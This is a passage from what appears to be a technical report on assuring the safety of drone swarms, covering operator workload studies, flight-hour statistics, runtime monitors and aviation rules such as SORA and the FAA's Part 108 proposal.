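In July 2025, a working group on flights in which a few people supervise many drones met at NASA's Langley Research Center. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a study that Julie Adams of Oregon State University presented there, carried out with the drone delivery company Wing. Pilots supervised drones flying from 10 to 24 launch sites, known as nests. They had to keep a drone clear of one other aircraft in some trials and handle two such conflicts in others, and some trials added difficult weather. The researchers measured the pilots' workload, where they looked, how often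 they used the controls and how well they understood what was going on (situation awareness).

Workload stayed low to moderate in all conditions. Going from 10 to 24 nests made no major difference to workload or awareness, although the pilots used the controls more often. Awareness improved slightly with more drones in the air. A single conflict raised workload moderately, and the increase did not depend on the number of drones or nests.

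When pilots faced two conflicts at once, their measured workload was at its lowest, but their situation awareness fell. They looked at the relevant part of the display and did less, so a monitoring system that relied on workload alone would have rated this condition the easiest, even though it is the one most like a swarm in trouble.

The study supports the claim that a pilot can supervise drones from as many as 24 launch sites when the drones rarely need help. It is weaker evidence for a search because search drones, unlike delivery drones flying known routes, produce possible sightings that somebody has to judge. Adams also concluded that communication requirements, rather than the number of drones, drove changes in performance and workload. In a forest search, the operator has to talk to ground teams and a command post while the links to the drones are intermittent.

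The number of drones still affects how often two problems occur at once. If each drone needs its operator's attention 5% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more need it at the same moment 1.4% of the time with four drones, 8.6% with ten, and 34% with 24. The average workload can seem manageable at all three sizes even though these overlaps become much more common.

Under NASA's plan for its own flights at Langley, an operator hands a faulty drone to a second operator, who can concentrate on it while the first looks after the healthy ones. The Melbourne crew did this once, when the copilot took control of a drone that was flying away and switched off its motors. The method works for one or two faults, but not when a common cause produces 400, because there aren't enough operators to take over that many drones.

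A hand-over also needs a working link. At the same meeting, Chris Lyman of the US Army's aviation research centre said the Army still had problems with limited communications and inconsistent status updates. He also listed the problem of checking that whoever takes over a drone has the right to control it and that nobody has compromised it. Armed forces have the strongest reasons to fly swarms through jamming, but they publish little about how often those swarms fail.

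### How many hours without an accident would be enough

There appears to be no published accident rate per flight hour for decentralised swarms. A rate cannot be calculated from the drone show accidents alone because that also requires the total hours flown, and a rate for pre-programmed shows would not apply to search swarms anyway.

It is possible to work out how much flying a convincing rate would take, because the rule of three works for hours as well as for trials. If accidents happen at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−rT). An operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below r once this chance has fallen to 5%, which happens at:

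T = ln(20) / r, or about 3 / r

Showing that the accident rate is below one per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 accident-free hours. The table converts these hours into 25-minute flights with ten drones. The third column counts each drone's hours separately, so one flight adds 4.2 hours. The last column counts only the time the swarm is in the air, so one flight adds 25 minutes.

| Rate to be shown | Accident-free hours | Flights, counting drone hours | Flights, counting swarm hours |
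|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 720 | 7,200 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 7,200 | 72,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 72,000 | 720,000 |

Drone hours are a suitable measure for failures that affect one aircraft, such as a broken motor, but failures with a common cause are better measured in swarm hours, because ten drones in the same gust provide only one test of how the swarm handles gusts. An operator who flew ten missions a day would need 72 days to reach the smallest number in the table and almost 200 years to reach the largest. A single accident would raise the requirement by more than half, from 3 / r to about 4.7 / r.

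The published tests are far below this scale. In the SwarmNxt experiments, six drones flew indoors for about two hours without colliding, which rules out only rates above roughly three collisions in two hours. Experience can also mislead people. The pilot in command in Melbourne had flown 32 shows and rehearsals, totaling about six hours. Even if every one had gone perfectly, that record would be consistent with an accident in one show out of eleven.

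Security patrols could build up flight hours much faster. Each Sunflower Labs drone can fly up to eight hours a day, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. One pilot position with six drones always in the air would log 144 drone hours a day and pass 30,000 in about seven months. Those hours would be good evidence about motors, batteries and weather, but poor evidence about decentralised decisions, because a person supervises every flight over a working communications link.

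Changes to the system also make earlier flight hours weaker evidence of reliability. In Melbourne, the company's second batch of drones came with a new version of the manufacturer's ground software, and the company's pilots missed an important function. In a swarm that makes its own decisions, an update to the rules for sharing out strips could create a failure that thousands of earlier hours could not have revealed.

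The hours also have to include the conditions that make decentralised control necessary. If drones lose contact with their neighbours during 1% of flight time, 3,000 accident-free hours would include only 30 with broken links, enough to rule out only an accident rate above one in ten hours under those conditions. To show a rate below one in 1,000 hours during lost contact, an operator would need about 300,000 ordinary hours or would have to cut the links on purpose.

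## How a safety argument for a swarm is built

No operator can wait for 300,000 accident-free flight hours before a swarm's first search. The safety case therefore has to combine the swarm's flight record with other evidence, such as hazard analysis, proofs, simulations and tests in which faults are introduced deliberately.

Approving each drone separately does not show that the swarm is safe. Suppose a manufacturer shows that its drone, on losing its radio link, climbs to 60 metres and flies straight home without hitting anything. If a jammer cuts off ten of these drones at once, all ten fly to the same clearing at the same height, which puts them on collision courses even though each is doing what the manufacturer showed to be safe.

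Most standards cover only individual machines. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *AERoS* that the ISO standards for service and industrial robots do not cover safety problems that emerge from a group. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in fault-tolerant drone designs in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*. A drone with a serious fault typically lands on its own, without alerting its neighbours that another drone must finish its part of the search.

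### Looking for hazards with a checklist

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, propose ten questions for engineers to answer before a swarm leaves the laboratory. Four concern the whole project: whether the use is ethical, whether it is legal, whether anyone could analyse a failure afterwards, and whether users can stop unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, harmful behaviour and security, each for a single robot and for the swarm. The table applies those six to the forest search.

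| | One drone | The whole swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | A drone falls on a rescuer | Ten drones land in the same clearing |
| Harmful behaviour | A drone with a dead camera marks its strip as searched | A split leaves a strip that each half expects the other to search |
| Security | An attacker takes over one drone | Invented members claim strips that nobody searches |

Hunt and Hauert's example is an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour. A robot that fails switches itself off and floats, and a stop message sends all the robots to one area for collection. Neither measure works for drones, since a drone that switches off falls and drones heading for the same area may collide. Their safety questions can be reused for other kinds of swarm, but most of the answers have to be worked out again.

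Hunt and Hauert suggest that the robots or an external camera system keep short recordings for analysing failures, like an aircraft's flight recorder. These recordings matter more without a central controller, because no single computer logs what the whole group did. Investigators would have to line up recordings from different drones, so the drones' clocks would have to agree.

In the abstract of a 2026 keynote, *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, Hauert still cites the checklist and calls for systematic ways to engineer emergent behaviour. Hauert also argues that robots should exchange information across the whole swarm, or nearly all of it, as well as with their neighbours. A swarm that came to depend on this wider exchange would lose some of its protection against broken links.

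### From one robot's fault to a group requirement

A checklist helps engineers find hazards but does not tell them how much of each to accept. AERoS, which stands for Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms, adds measurable limits. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted it from a process for assuring machine-learning software. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Developers describe the robots, their surroundings and the group behaviour they want, and list the hazards the whole swarm could cause.
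2. **Requirements.** They turn the hazards into measurable limits, then check these by expert review and simulation.
3. **Data.** They decide which conditions the tests must include, such as each type of fault, and how far the robots can communicate.
4. **Behaviour.** They write rules for the individual robots and test whether the group then behaves as intended.
5. **Verification.** They check each requirement with a method that suits it, such as simulation for a faulty wheel or probabilistic model checking for how long robots stand still.
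6. **Deployment.** They put the rules on the real robots, log the differences they expect between tests and everyday use, and run trials in which they can shut down the whole swarm.

At each stage, developers also fill in a template argument that links their safety claims to the evidence. The six completed arguments together form the safety case. If developers find a problem, they go back to an earlier stage.

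The case study is a swarm of wheeled robots that stores and fetches coats at public events. To find group hazards, developers trace how a fault in one robot affects the others. For example, a robot whose wheel motor fails might stop in a passage, and its neighbours might bunch up as they steer round it and block an escape route. The safety requirement limits the outcome for the whole swarm, so it applies whichever robot failed. Abeywickrama and colleagues caution that causes and effects are harder to separate in a real sequence than a simple chain suggests.

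Many of the requirements cover normal, degraded and worst-case operation. In normal operation, for example, the swarm must have "< 1 high-impact (V > 0.5m/s) collisions across a day of faultless operation", meaning no collisions at speeds (V) above 0.5 m/s.

| Condition | Collisions above 0.5 metres a second | Robots standing still outside the delivery area |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fewer than 1 a day | Fewer than 10% |
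| Degraded: 10% of robots cannot communicate | Less than 0.1% more than normal | Less than 10% more than normal |
| Worst case | Fewer than 2 a day | Fewer than 20% |

Nobody could test the 0.1% limit on real robots. Even if normal operation produced one collision a day, ruling out a 0.1% increase would take more than five million days of operation in each condition, because the counts would vary so much by chance. Limits set as a percentage of robots also depend on the size of the swarm. "Fewer than 10%" allows nine stationary robots in a swarm of 100 but none in a swarm of ten.

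Abeywickrama and colleagues based the limits on the hazards, the available measurements and what the robots can do, rather than on accident records. They leave a worked example of the whole process to later research. One requirement allows the robots to operate only where people carry devices that reveal their location, so it could not apply to a search for a missing walker.

### A requirement for ten search drones

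For the forest search, suppose drone 5's radio fails while the drone keeps flying. After five minutes its claim to strip 5 expires, and drone 6 enters the strip to finish it. Neither drone receives the other's position, so a fault in one radio has put two drones on a possible collision course. An illustrative requirement could limit how often any two drones come within 10 metres of each other:

| Condition | Permitted frequency | Simulated searches needed, with no violation |
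|---|---|---|
| Normal: all radios work | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 searches | 30,000 |
| Degraded: one radio is dead | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 such searches | 3,000 |
| Worst case: jamming cuts every link | Fewer than 1 in 100 such searches | 300 |

The limits are looser for rarer conditions. If one radio fails in 10% of searches and jamming cuts every link in 1%, each row contributes at most one violation per 10,000 searches. The last column comes from the rule of three.

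The argument would need several kinds of evidence. Model checking could show whether the rules for claiming strips ever allow two drones into the same strip at the same height. Simulations would have to include radio failures at different times and places, along with realistic wind, position errors and bursts of lost messages.

Flight tests could not confirm the numbers directly. Thirty flights without a violation, each with one radio switched off, would show only that the violation rate is below about 10%. But engineers can also measure how close the drones came on each flight and compare that with the simulator's prediction for the same flight. If drones regularly come within 25 metres when the simulator predicts 40, the 3,000 clean simulations are much weaker evidence.

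The operator would also need records of how often radios fail. If a radio fails in a fifth of searches rather than a tenth, the limit for the degraded condition must drop to 1 in 2,000 to keep the overall risk the same.

### When simulation and real robots disagree

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a safety rule for cloakroom robots. Five robots moved three carriers around a room 3.7 metres square. The rule barred robots from a red zone in front of the fire exit and allowed no more than one at a time in the amber zone around it. The researchers tested the rule with a probabilistic model checker, 1,000 runs of a simple simulation, ten runs of a detailed physics simulation and five runs with real robots.

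All four methods showed that the swarm broke the rule, but the detailed simulation and the real robots gave different results for how badly it did so. The table gives average times in runs of 200 seconds.

| | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

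Abeywickrama and colleagues saw the agreement on the violation as a good reason to change the design. They proposed placing a Bluetooth beacon at the exit for the robots to avoid, then repeating all the tests. They attributed the timing differences to the robots' random movements and to small simulation errors that add up over a run. They suggested that more trials might narrow the gap, but real trials cost too much to check this. They did not adjust the simulator.

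Chance may explain part of the gap, but the real robots did worse on all three measures, which suggests that the simulation is too optimistic. If the rule had allowed 60 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in simulation but failed in reality. A cautious developer would require simulated results to beat a limit by at least the gap already measured, here a factor of 1.6 to 4.

The agreement between the four methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the model checker's probabilities came from the two simulations, and any error in the simulations carried over into the model. Only the real robots provided an independent check, and the tracking cameras recorded their positions only 79% to 90% of the time.

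The verification engineers also pointed out that the simple simulation had no separate step for delivering a carrier, so the designers added one. Model checking showed that the simulated robots were more often avoiding obstacles than working, and the researchers plan to add random time limits to keep robots from getting stuck. The simulated search drones that waited forever for a trapped neighbour's vote had a similar problem.

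The University of York's *Safe Airframe Inspection using Multiple UAVs (SAFEMUV)* describes a project on drone teams that inspect aircraft together. The project team derived its safety objectives from a regulators' method for assessing risk. It then used fuzzing, in which software generates many unusual test conditions and looks for those that cause failures. The team planned to find revealing scenarios in simulation and repeat them in a flight arena, and it had started the simulations and was preparing the arena. The project addresses unreliable communication and drones with conflicting information about the situation, which are also problems for a search swarm.

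Fuzzing is useful because there are too many combinations of failures to test them all. If one of ten drones can lose its radio at any second of a 25-minute flight, there are 15,000 cases. If two can, there are about 101 million, and simulating them all at one minute each would take more than 190 years. Fuzzing is better at finding flaws than at proving there are none, because it does not show that the cases it skips are safe.

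### Runtime assurance step by step

Because tests cannot cover every case, designers also build in safeguards that act during flight. In runtime assurance, complex software such as the swarm's planner flies the drone while a simple, trusted monitor checks the drone. If the drone gets close to a limit, the monitor switches to a backup action. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch, which are much simpler than the planner. The collision check in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* works this way, with braking as the backup.

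In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), each plan follows the normal path up to a switching time and a backup path after it. The backup path must end in a set of safe states where the backup controller can keep the drone indefinitely. Hovering does not meet this requirement because the battery runs out, so a drone that hovers still needs a plan for landing.

Giacomossi and colleagues extend runtime assurance to swarms by having each drone's monitor report its condition to the others. Their design puts the monitor on separate hardware and is meant for drones of more than 10 kilograms. In their example, a six-motor drone goes through these steps:

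1. One motor loses 40% of its thrust.
2. Within 50 milliseconds, the monitor detects the drone's unusual rotation and a spike in electric current.
3. Within 100 milliseconds, the monitor limits the drone's speed and makes the flight computer switch to flying on four motors.
4. Within 200 milliseconds, the swarm software broadcasts that the drone's propulsion is degraded.
5. Within 500 milliseconds, the neighbours reassign its search area. The damaged drone becomes a radio relay.

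Neighbouring drones can reassign the area by auction. The auction sets a degraded drone's cost to infinity for any task that needs agility, so the drone never wins one. But if its swarm software has also crashed, it cannot broadcast its condition, and its neighbours detect the problem only when its heartbeat messages stop.

The 100-millisecond limit comes from how quickly a drone tips over after a fault:

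time available = √(2 × largest recoverable tilt / angular acceleration)

Giacomossi and colleagues assume that a drone can recover from a tilt of up to 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians. In their example of the worst fault, the angular acceleration is 120 radians per second squared, so the drone reaches that tilt in 93 milliseconds. They report a range of 80 to 150 milliseconds and say it supports the 100-millisecond target, but the target is slightly too slow for their own example. A motor that loses only part of its thrust would leave more time.

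They also calculate how reliable the monitor has to be. They assume that the flight computer has one dangerous fault per 10,000 hours and that the monitor itself fails once in 100 million hours. If the monitor catches a share C of the faults, the crash rate per hour is:

crash rate = 10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸

To keep the crash rate below Giacomossi and colleagues' target of one in 10 million hours, C must be greater than 0.9991, which means the monitor can miss at most about nine faults in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,300 deliberately introduced faults without a miss, and those faults would have to resemble the ones that occur in service. They leave these tests, and all flights, to future work.

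The calculation leaves out a second failure after the monitor has contained the first. The paper puts the probability of that failure at up to 1.7 in 100,000 during a ten-minute flight home and wrongly states that this is below its target. Multiplied by the probability of the first fault, it is well below the target, so the conclusion holds for a drone that flies home. In the example, however, the damaged drone stays in the air as a relay, which the figure for a flight home does not cover.

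### Monitoring a whole fleet, and drones that distrust each other

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi has designed a form of runtime assurance for whole fleets. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* describes three levels. Each drone monitors itself, a more capable drone or the group as a whole monitors the fleet, and a ground station can override both. The software grades problems by severity:

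| Grade | Example | Effect on the mission |
|---|---|---|
| A | One drone's sensor is slightly out of calibration | None |
| B | One drone briefly loses contact with the swarm | Moderate, usually recoverable |
| C | Jamming blocks satellite positioning for part of the swarm | Serious, possibly recoverable |
| D | A cyber-attack hits the control system of the whole swarm | Threatens the entire mission |

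A drone reports a grade D problem straight to the ground station. This makes sense while the link works, but an attack on the whole swarm may well cut the link too, so the drones need a rule for what to do when no answer comes. At the middle level, TII also allows the drones to reach consensus before acting, which raises the problems with splits and false reports described in the theory of agreement.

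TII's *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety* proposes that drones keep checking each other instead of trusting every member of the swarm. When one drone reports something unusual, others either confirm it or classify the drone as faulty, and the swarm discounts data from a faulty or hacked member. If a drone behaves erratically, a more capable "mother" drone might take control of it to keep it from crashing into a crowd.

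These checks would catch a drone that reports a fire where its neighbours detect none. They would not catch the dead camera over strip 7, even if a second drone flew over the same ground. In an empty strip, a working camera and a broken one both produce a report that nobody is there. To detect the fault, the drones would have to compare their pictures or look for an object the operator had placed there beforehand. Allowing one drone to take control of another also gives attackers a new target, because whoever takes over the mother drone could steer the rest.

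TII presents both ideas as designs, without flight results. Wind caused the 2023 Melbourne losses, but TII blames a technical glitch and uses the losses to argue for better runtime assurance. An automatic alarm at the drones' wind limit would have been a much simpler safeguard. TII also calls AERoS a good first effort and wants it to cover attacks such as false satellite signals.

### Which action is safe?

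A monitor needs a safe action to switch to, and for a drone over a forest each option carries risks.

| Action | Main risks | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Land at once | Hitting people, trees or water, and losing the drone | The drone can no longer navigate or is about to lose power |
| Hover | Draining the battery and blocking other drones | The problem is likely to pass within a minute or two |
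| Return home | Crossing other drones' paths and arriving together | The drone flies well but has lost contact |
| Continue | Making the fault worse or acting on old data | The fault is minor, or stopping would endanger people below |

In Giacomossi and colleagues' design, a drone lands if its satellite positioning becomes too poor, returns home if it loses the mesh network, and slows down if a motor or the battery weakens. Each drone flies home at its own height to prevent collisions, but the drones still have to land in turn. If each landing takes 30 seconds, the tenth drone waits four and a half minutes, which uses 18% of a 25-minute battery. The rules would therefore have to keep that much charge in reserve.

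The return rule also depends on how long a drone waits before it treats the network as lost. Suppose it has one neighbour in range, each sends a heartbeat every second, and the radio loses 40% of messages, as in the outdoor collision test. A drone that goes home after five missed heartbeats in a row would turn back in less than three minutes on average. Waiting for ten would raise the average to more than four hours. These figures assume that each message is lost independently, but a ridge can easily block a link for ten seconds. A longer wait would therefore suit the forest better, although the drone would fly for longer without knowing where its neighbours are.

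Jamming can block the radio and satellite positioning at the same time. The rules then require a drone both to return home and to land, and because it cannot navigate, it has to land. All ten would come down wherever they were, perhaps among the rescue teams. Drones that can hold their positions relative to each other, like those of the Prague group, might have time to find a better place to land.

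A drone can also choose its action according to how serious its condition is. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for rescue drones as part of the EU project SESAME. A ground station assigns tasks to the three drones, so control is not decentralised, but software continually updates a separate safety certificate for each drone. The certificate combines the accuracy of the drone's navigation with the reliability of its motors, battery and communications. The result is one of five actions: continue and accept extra work, continue, hold position, return to base or land, or make an emergency landing. A separate check over all three drones then determines whether the mission can go ahead as planned or the healthy drones need to take over some tasks.

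In one test scenario, a drone's battery overheated and its charge dropped from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without the system, the drone went straight back to base for a new battery, which would take about a minute. With it, the drone carried on and finished its mission after about 510 seconds. Availability, the share of time the drone could work, rose from 80% to 91%.

This is a gain in reliability, although Nikolaou and colleagues present it as an improvement in safety. The system let the drone fly until its estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, at about the time the mission ended. Flying on with a battery that will probably fail may be justified over empty ground if someone's life depends on the search. If the drone is flying over a rescue team, replacing the battery would be much safer.

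Other functions of the system do more for safety and search quality. When false messages led a drone off course, the software detected the attack, and another drone helped the diverted one land precisely without satellite positioning. In a test of person detection, the software rated detection from a high-flying drone's pictures as too uncertain, so the drone flew lower. The uncertainty fell from above 90% to about 75%, and Nikolaou and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.8% after the descent. When the software rates a missed person as a serious risk, it can also order another search of the same area.

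### Objections and replies

The numbers in these arguments are often guesses, because hardly anyone has records of how decentralised swarms fail. Limits such as fewer than one collision a day can make a safety case look more precise than the knowledge behind it. One way to address this is to keep updating the case after flights begin. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) notes that a traditional safety case typically reflects what engineers knew when they designed the system, and describes dynamic safety assurance, which continues throughout the system's service life.

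Records of near misses would probably be the most useful for a swarm. If drones come within 10 metres of each other a hundred times as often as they collide, the operator learns about separation a hundred times as fast as from collisions alone. These records don't exist before the first flights, which should therefore take place over empty land. The method also works only if the ratio of near misses to collisions stays roughly constant, and a software update can change that ratio.

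A more serious objection is that the monitor may fail together with the system it watches. Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes the two fail independently, and that a shared power supply or clock could make this assumption false. If 1% of faults disable both the flight computer and the monitor, the monitor can catch at most 99% of faults, and the crash rate is at least ten times their target.

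Their protection against collisions has a similar weakness. In their analysis, two drones of the same swarm collide only if both the planner that keeps them apart and the software that avoids nearby obstacles fail. But the two programs run on the same mission computer, so one crash could stop both. The monitor would detect the crash and trigger the backup action, but the drone might then have to fly home without collision avoidance, relying on its assigned height.

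Designers can respond by making the monitor more independent, as Giacomossi and colleagues do by giving it its own hardware. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) argues that a software monitor is still open to attack, and moves the last line of defence outside the digital system. That defence would also help against software errors, but not against wind that is too strong for every drone. Making each monitor independent of the rest of its drone also doesn't make the ten drones independent of each other. If all ten monitors have the same wrong limit, they will all make the same mistake at the same moment.

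Giacomossi and colleagues also follow aviation in ranking hazards by the harm an aircraft can do. They class an uncontrolled crash of one drone as "hazardous", which means it may happen less than once in 10 million hours. Failing to detect the missing person is only "minor" and may happen up to once in 1,000 hours. Software for detecting people therefore gets much less scrutiny than the flight controls, although a missed sighting could lead to the person's death. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), which collects the views of expert discussion groups, recommends that an assurance case for drones address how machines make decisions in uncertain surroundings. For a search swarm, this could include a separate limit on how often drones miss a visible person, which an operator could test by placing dummies along the strips.

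## What aviation regulators ask for

When an operator applies to fly a drone swarm, the regulator mainly asks how much danger the flights would pose to uninvolved people. How well the drones would search is largely the operator's own concern. In Europe, operators of medium-risk flights usually assess the danger using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, developed the method, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued version 2.5 in September 2025 under Decision 2025/018/R.

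### SORA version 2.5, step by step

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets targets of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours. Where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, the collision target is fewer than one per billion. Regulators chose these figures so that drones would endanger people not involved in the flight no more than crewed aviation does. The operator works through ten steps.

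| Steps | The operator's task | Ten drones over the forest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the drones, the area and the crew | Ten small quadcopters, out of the crew's sight |
| 2–3 | Find the ground risk class (1 to 10), then lower it with any precautions | Class 2 or 3 |
| 4–5 | Find the air risk class (a to d), then lower it with limits such as set flying times | Probably class b |
| 6 | Plan how to avoid crewed aircraft that come close anyway | Rescue helicopters |
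| 7 | Combine both classes into an assurance level (SAIL), from I to VI | Probably SAIL II |
| 8 | Show that drones will not stray outside the area | A virtual fence on each drone |
| 9 | Meet 17 safety objectives, more strictly at higher levels | Maintenance, training, human error, bad weather |
| 10 | Collect the evidence in one portfolio | The operator's application |

The ground risk class depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has adapted the same JARUS method, and its *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* includes a table of classes. A drone less than a metre across, with a top speed below 25 metres a second, is in class 2 over land with up to 5 people per square kilometre, class 3 with up to 50 and class 4 with up to 500. If 30 rescuers are walking through a forest of two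 square kilometres, there are 15 people per square kilometre, which puts the flight in class 3. EASA's targets protect only people who are not involved in the operation, so if all 30 rescuers knew the risk and agreed to take part, the missing walker would still count but the flight might drop to class 2.

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters so much:

deaths per hour = falls per hour × people per square metre × area endangered by one fall

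Suppose a falling drone kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres. With 15 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.00015 people on average, so the target of one death per million hours allows one fall every 150 hours. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it allows one every 50,000 hours. Each assurance level also corresponds to a maximum rate at which the operator may lose control.

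### Where SORA assumes one drone and a working link

The number of drones does not affect the ground risk class. This is reasonable for independent failures, because the safety target applies to each flight hour, but less so for common-cause failures. If jamming forces down all ten drones in a swarm once in 1,000 hours of swarm flight, each drone makes one forced landing per 1,000 hours, the same rate as if the drones had failed separately. However, the crew has to deal with ten emergencies at once.

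EASA briefly addresses operations in which several drones fly relative to each other. It recommends that the operator examine failures with a common cause and adapt SORA in consultation with the national authority. Its example is an entertainment display, not a swarm that makes its own decisions. EASA leaves the risk of two drones colliding to future revisions of SORA. For now, it expects anyone who flies several drones at once to have a strategy for keeping them apart. An operator could propose barrier functions or the overlapping-box check as that strategy, but SORA does not yet include a method for judging whether either is good enough.

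The link to the crew matters because SORA divides every operation into two states, "in control" and "loss of control". Under the CAA's definition, an operation is in control while the remote crew can manage the situation without endangering anyone. The crew has lost control if a drone leaves its authorised route and the pilot cannot steer it, or if an automatic failsafe starts, even while the drone is inside the permitted area.

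Suppose drone 4 returns to base and drone 5, out of the ground station's range, crosses over to finish drone 4's strip. If the authorisation gives each drone its own route, the crew has lost control of drone 5, although the swarm is working as designed. The operator can avoid this by applying for one flight volume over the whole forest, which the CAA's method allows for flights with changing paths.

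Flying home after a lost link would probably still count as a loss of control, since it is an automatic failsafe. A drone that waits for only a few missed heartbeats could turn back within minutes. The calculation above, which allows one fall every 150 hours, counts every loss of control as a fall, so including routine returns would make the swarm appear far more dangerous than it is.

### Two drones and seven people at an airport

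In *SORA Methodology for Multi-UAS Airframe Inspections in an Airport*, Martinez, Sanchez-Cuevas and colleagues (2021) applied the earlier version 2.0 of SORA to two drones photographing a parked cargo plane at Luxembourg Airport, as part of the SAFEMUV project on teams of inspection drones. They dealt with the gaps in SORA mostly by keeping the two flights separate. Each drone had its own side of the plane, its own flight volume and a 30-metre tether, and stayed between 3 and 7 metres from the fuselage at no more than 1 metre a second.

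Each drone also had a pilot, a ground station operator and an observer, and one coordinator oversaw both crews, so two drones needed seven people. Ten drones would need 31 people under the same arrangement. If one drone got into trouble, the coordinator would tell the other crew to stop and, if necessary, land. That is sensible beside a parked plane, but over the forest a weak battery in one drone would interrupt the whole search.

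A drone that lost its link would fly home automatically. If it didn't, the pilot would take manual control, which requires a working link. Automatic return was also the planned response to losing satellite positioning, even though that loss makes it harder for a drone to find its way.

Martinez and colleagues expected the authorities to approve the inspection, but found that SORA gave limited support for operations with several drones or with autonomous ones. They also cite Janik and colleagues, who analysed emergency response and found that SORA 2.0 did not cover operations with several drones or the safety of rescue work.

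### Britain's exclusion

Under the text in force until the end of September 2026, British operators could not use the CAA's version of SORA for multiple simultaneous operations, in which one operator or crew flies several drones at once. The CAA said these operations needed a separate application or a policy it had not yet released, and told applicants to contact it before starting. It scheduled an amended text for 1 October 2026, so the exclusion may no longer apply.

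In the EU, the operator and the national authority can start from SORA and discuss what to change, but British operators and their regulator have no published method to start from because of the exclusion.

### American waivers

The standard American rules for small drones require each drone to stay within sight of its pilot and allow a pilot to fly only one at a time. An operator needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to exceed either limit. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Ryent, a Michigan company, waives both, allowing one pilot to fly several drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

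Titan Protection received permission to operate up to four drones per pilot in several states by amending a BVLOS waiver it already held, according to DroneLife's *Titan Protection Receives FAA Approval for One-to-Many Drone Operations* (2026). The company's record of safe flights and the reliability of its software were key to the approval. The software also screens out events such as passing wildlife, so the pilot sees only incidents involving people or vehicles.

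The waiver limits the drones to 100 feet (about 30 metres) above the ground or an obstacle. In the forest search, the ten drones fly at heights from 40 to 85 metres to stay clear of each other, so over trees 20 metres tall, only the three lowest would be within the limit.

Titan's route to approval shows how an operator can gain more freedom in stages, first flying one drone per pilot and then several. Such supervised flights would count for much less towards the approval of a decentralised swarm.

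### What the Part 108 proposal would change

The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, published on 7 August 2025, proposes standing rules, known as Part 108, to replace most waivers for flying drones beyond visual line of sight. Low-risk operators would need only a permit. Operators with larger fleets, or larger or faster drones, would need a certificate. According to the FAA's fact sheet, the agency would conduct a thorough review before issuing one.

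The FAA's proposal sets no fixed number of drones per person. According to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a company could not give a flight coordinator, the person who directs the flights, more aircraft than the coordinator can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would assess this against standards it had approved and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, would judge each plan to fly several drones case by case. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts find the treatment of oversight inconsistent because, in selected cases, a single supervisor could oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones.

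The requirement is hard to meet mainly because it covers emergencies. One person who can watch ten healthy search drones could not steer all ten if jamming cut them off at the same moment. A swarm could meet the requirement only if its drones handled most emergencies themselves, and the operator would have to prove that they do.

Operators would also have to ensure reliable communications and have a procedure for lost links. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticises the phrase "adequate communications coverage" because the FAA set no technical threshold for it. Without one, an operator might argue that coverage with short gaps is adequate for drones that can work through them, but an inspector might reasonably conclude that a valley with no signal lacks adequate coverage. The same article suggests 95% reliability as part of a clearer definition of large-scale operations. In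 the outdoor test of eight drones, only about 60% of the messages between drones arrived, although the proposal mainly concerns the link to the operator.

Public safety agencies would fall under a category called "civic interest". A ten-drone search would probably be within the fleet limit if that limit resembles the 25 active drones that News/Media Alliance's *FAA Releases Drone Rulemaking* gives for aerial surveying permits. Pillsbury lists other conditions, including FAA approval of the intended flight area and take-off from designated sites with controlled access. These would be harder for a rescue service to meet because it can't know in advance where someone will get lost. Jason Day, who writes about public safety for Autonomy Global, also describes security vetting for staff and calls the overall approach potentially burdensome.

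The FAA's final Part 108 rule was due on 7 December 2026, sixteen months after the proposal. It had been under review at the White House's regulatory office since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The FAA missed the deadline, and the review was still under way the next day (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the rule takes effect, American operators need waivers.

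### Standards for one person and many drones

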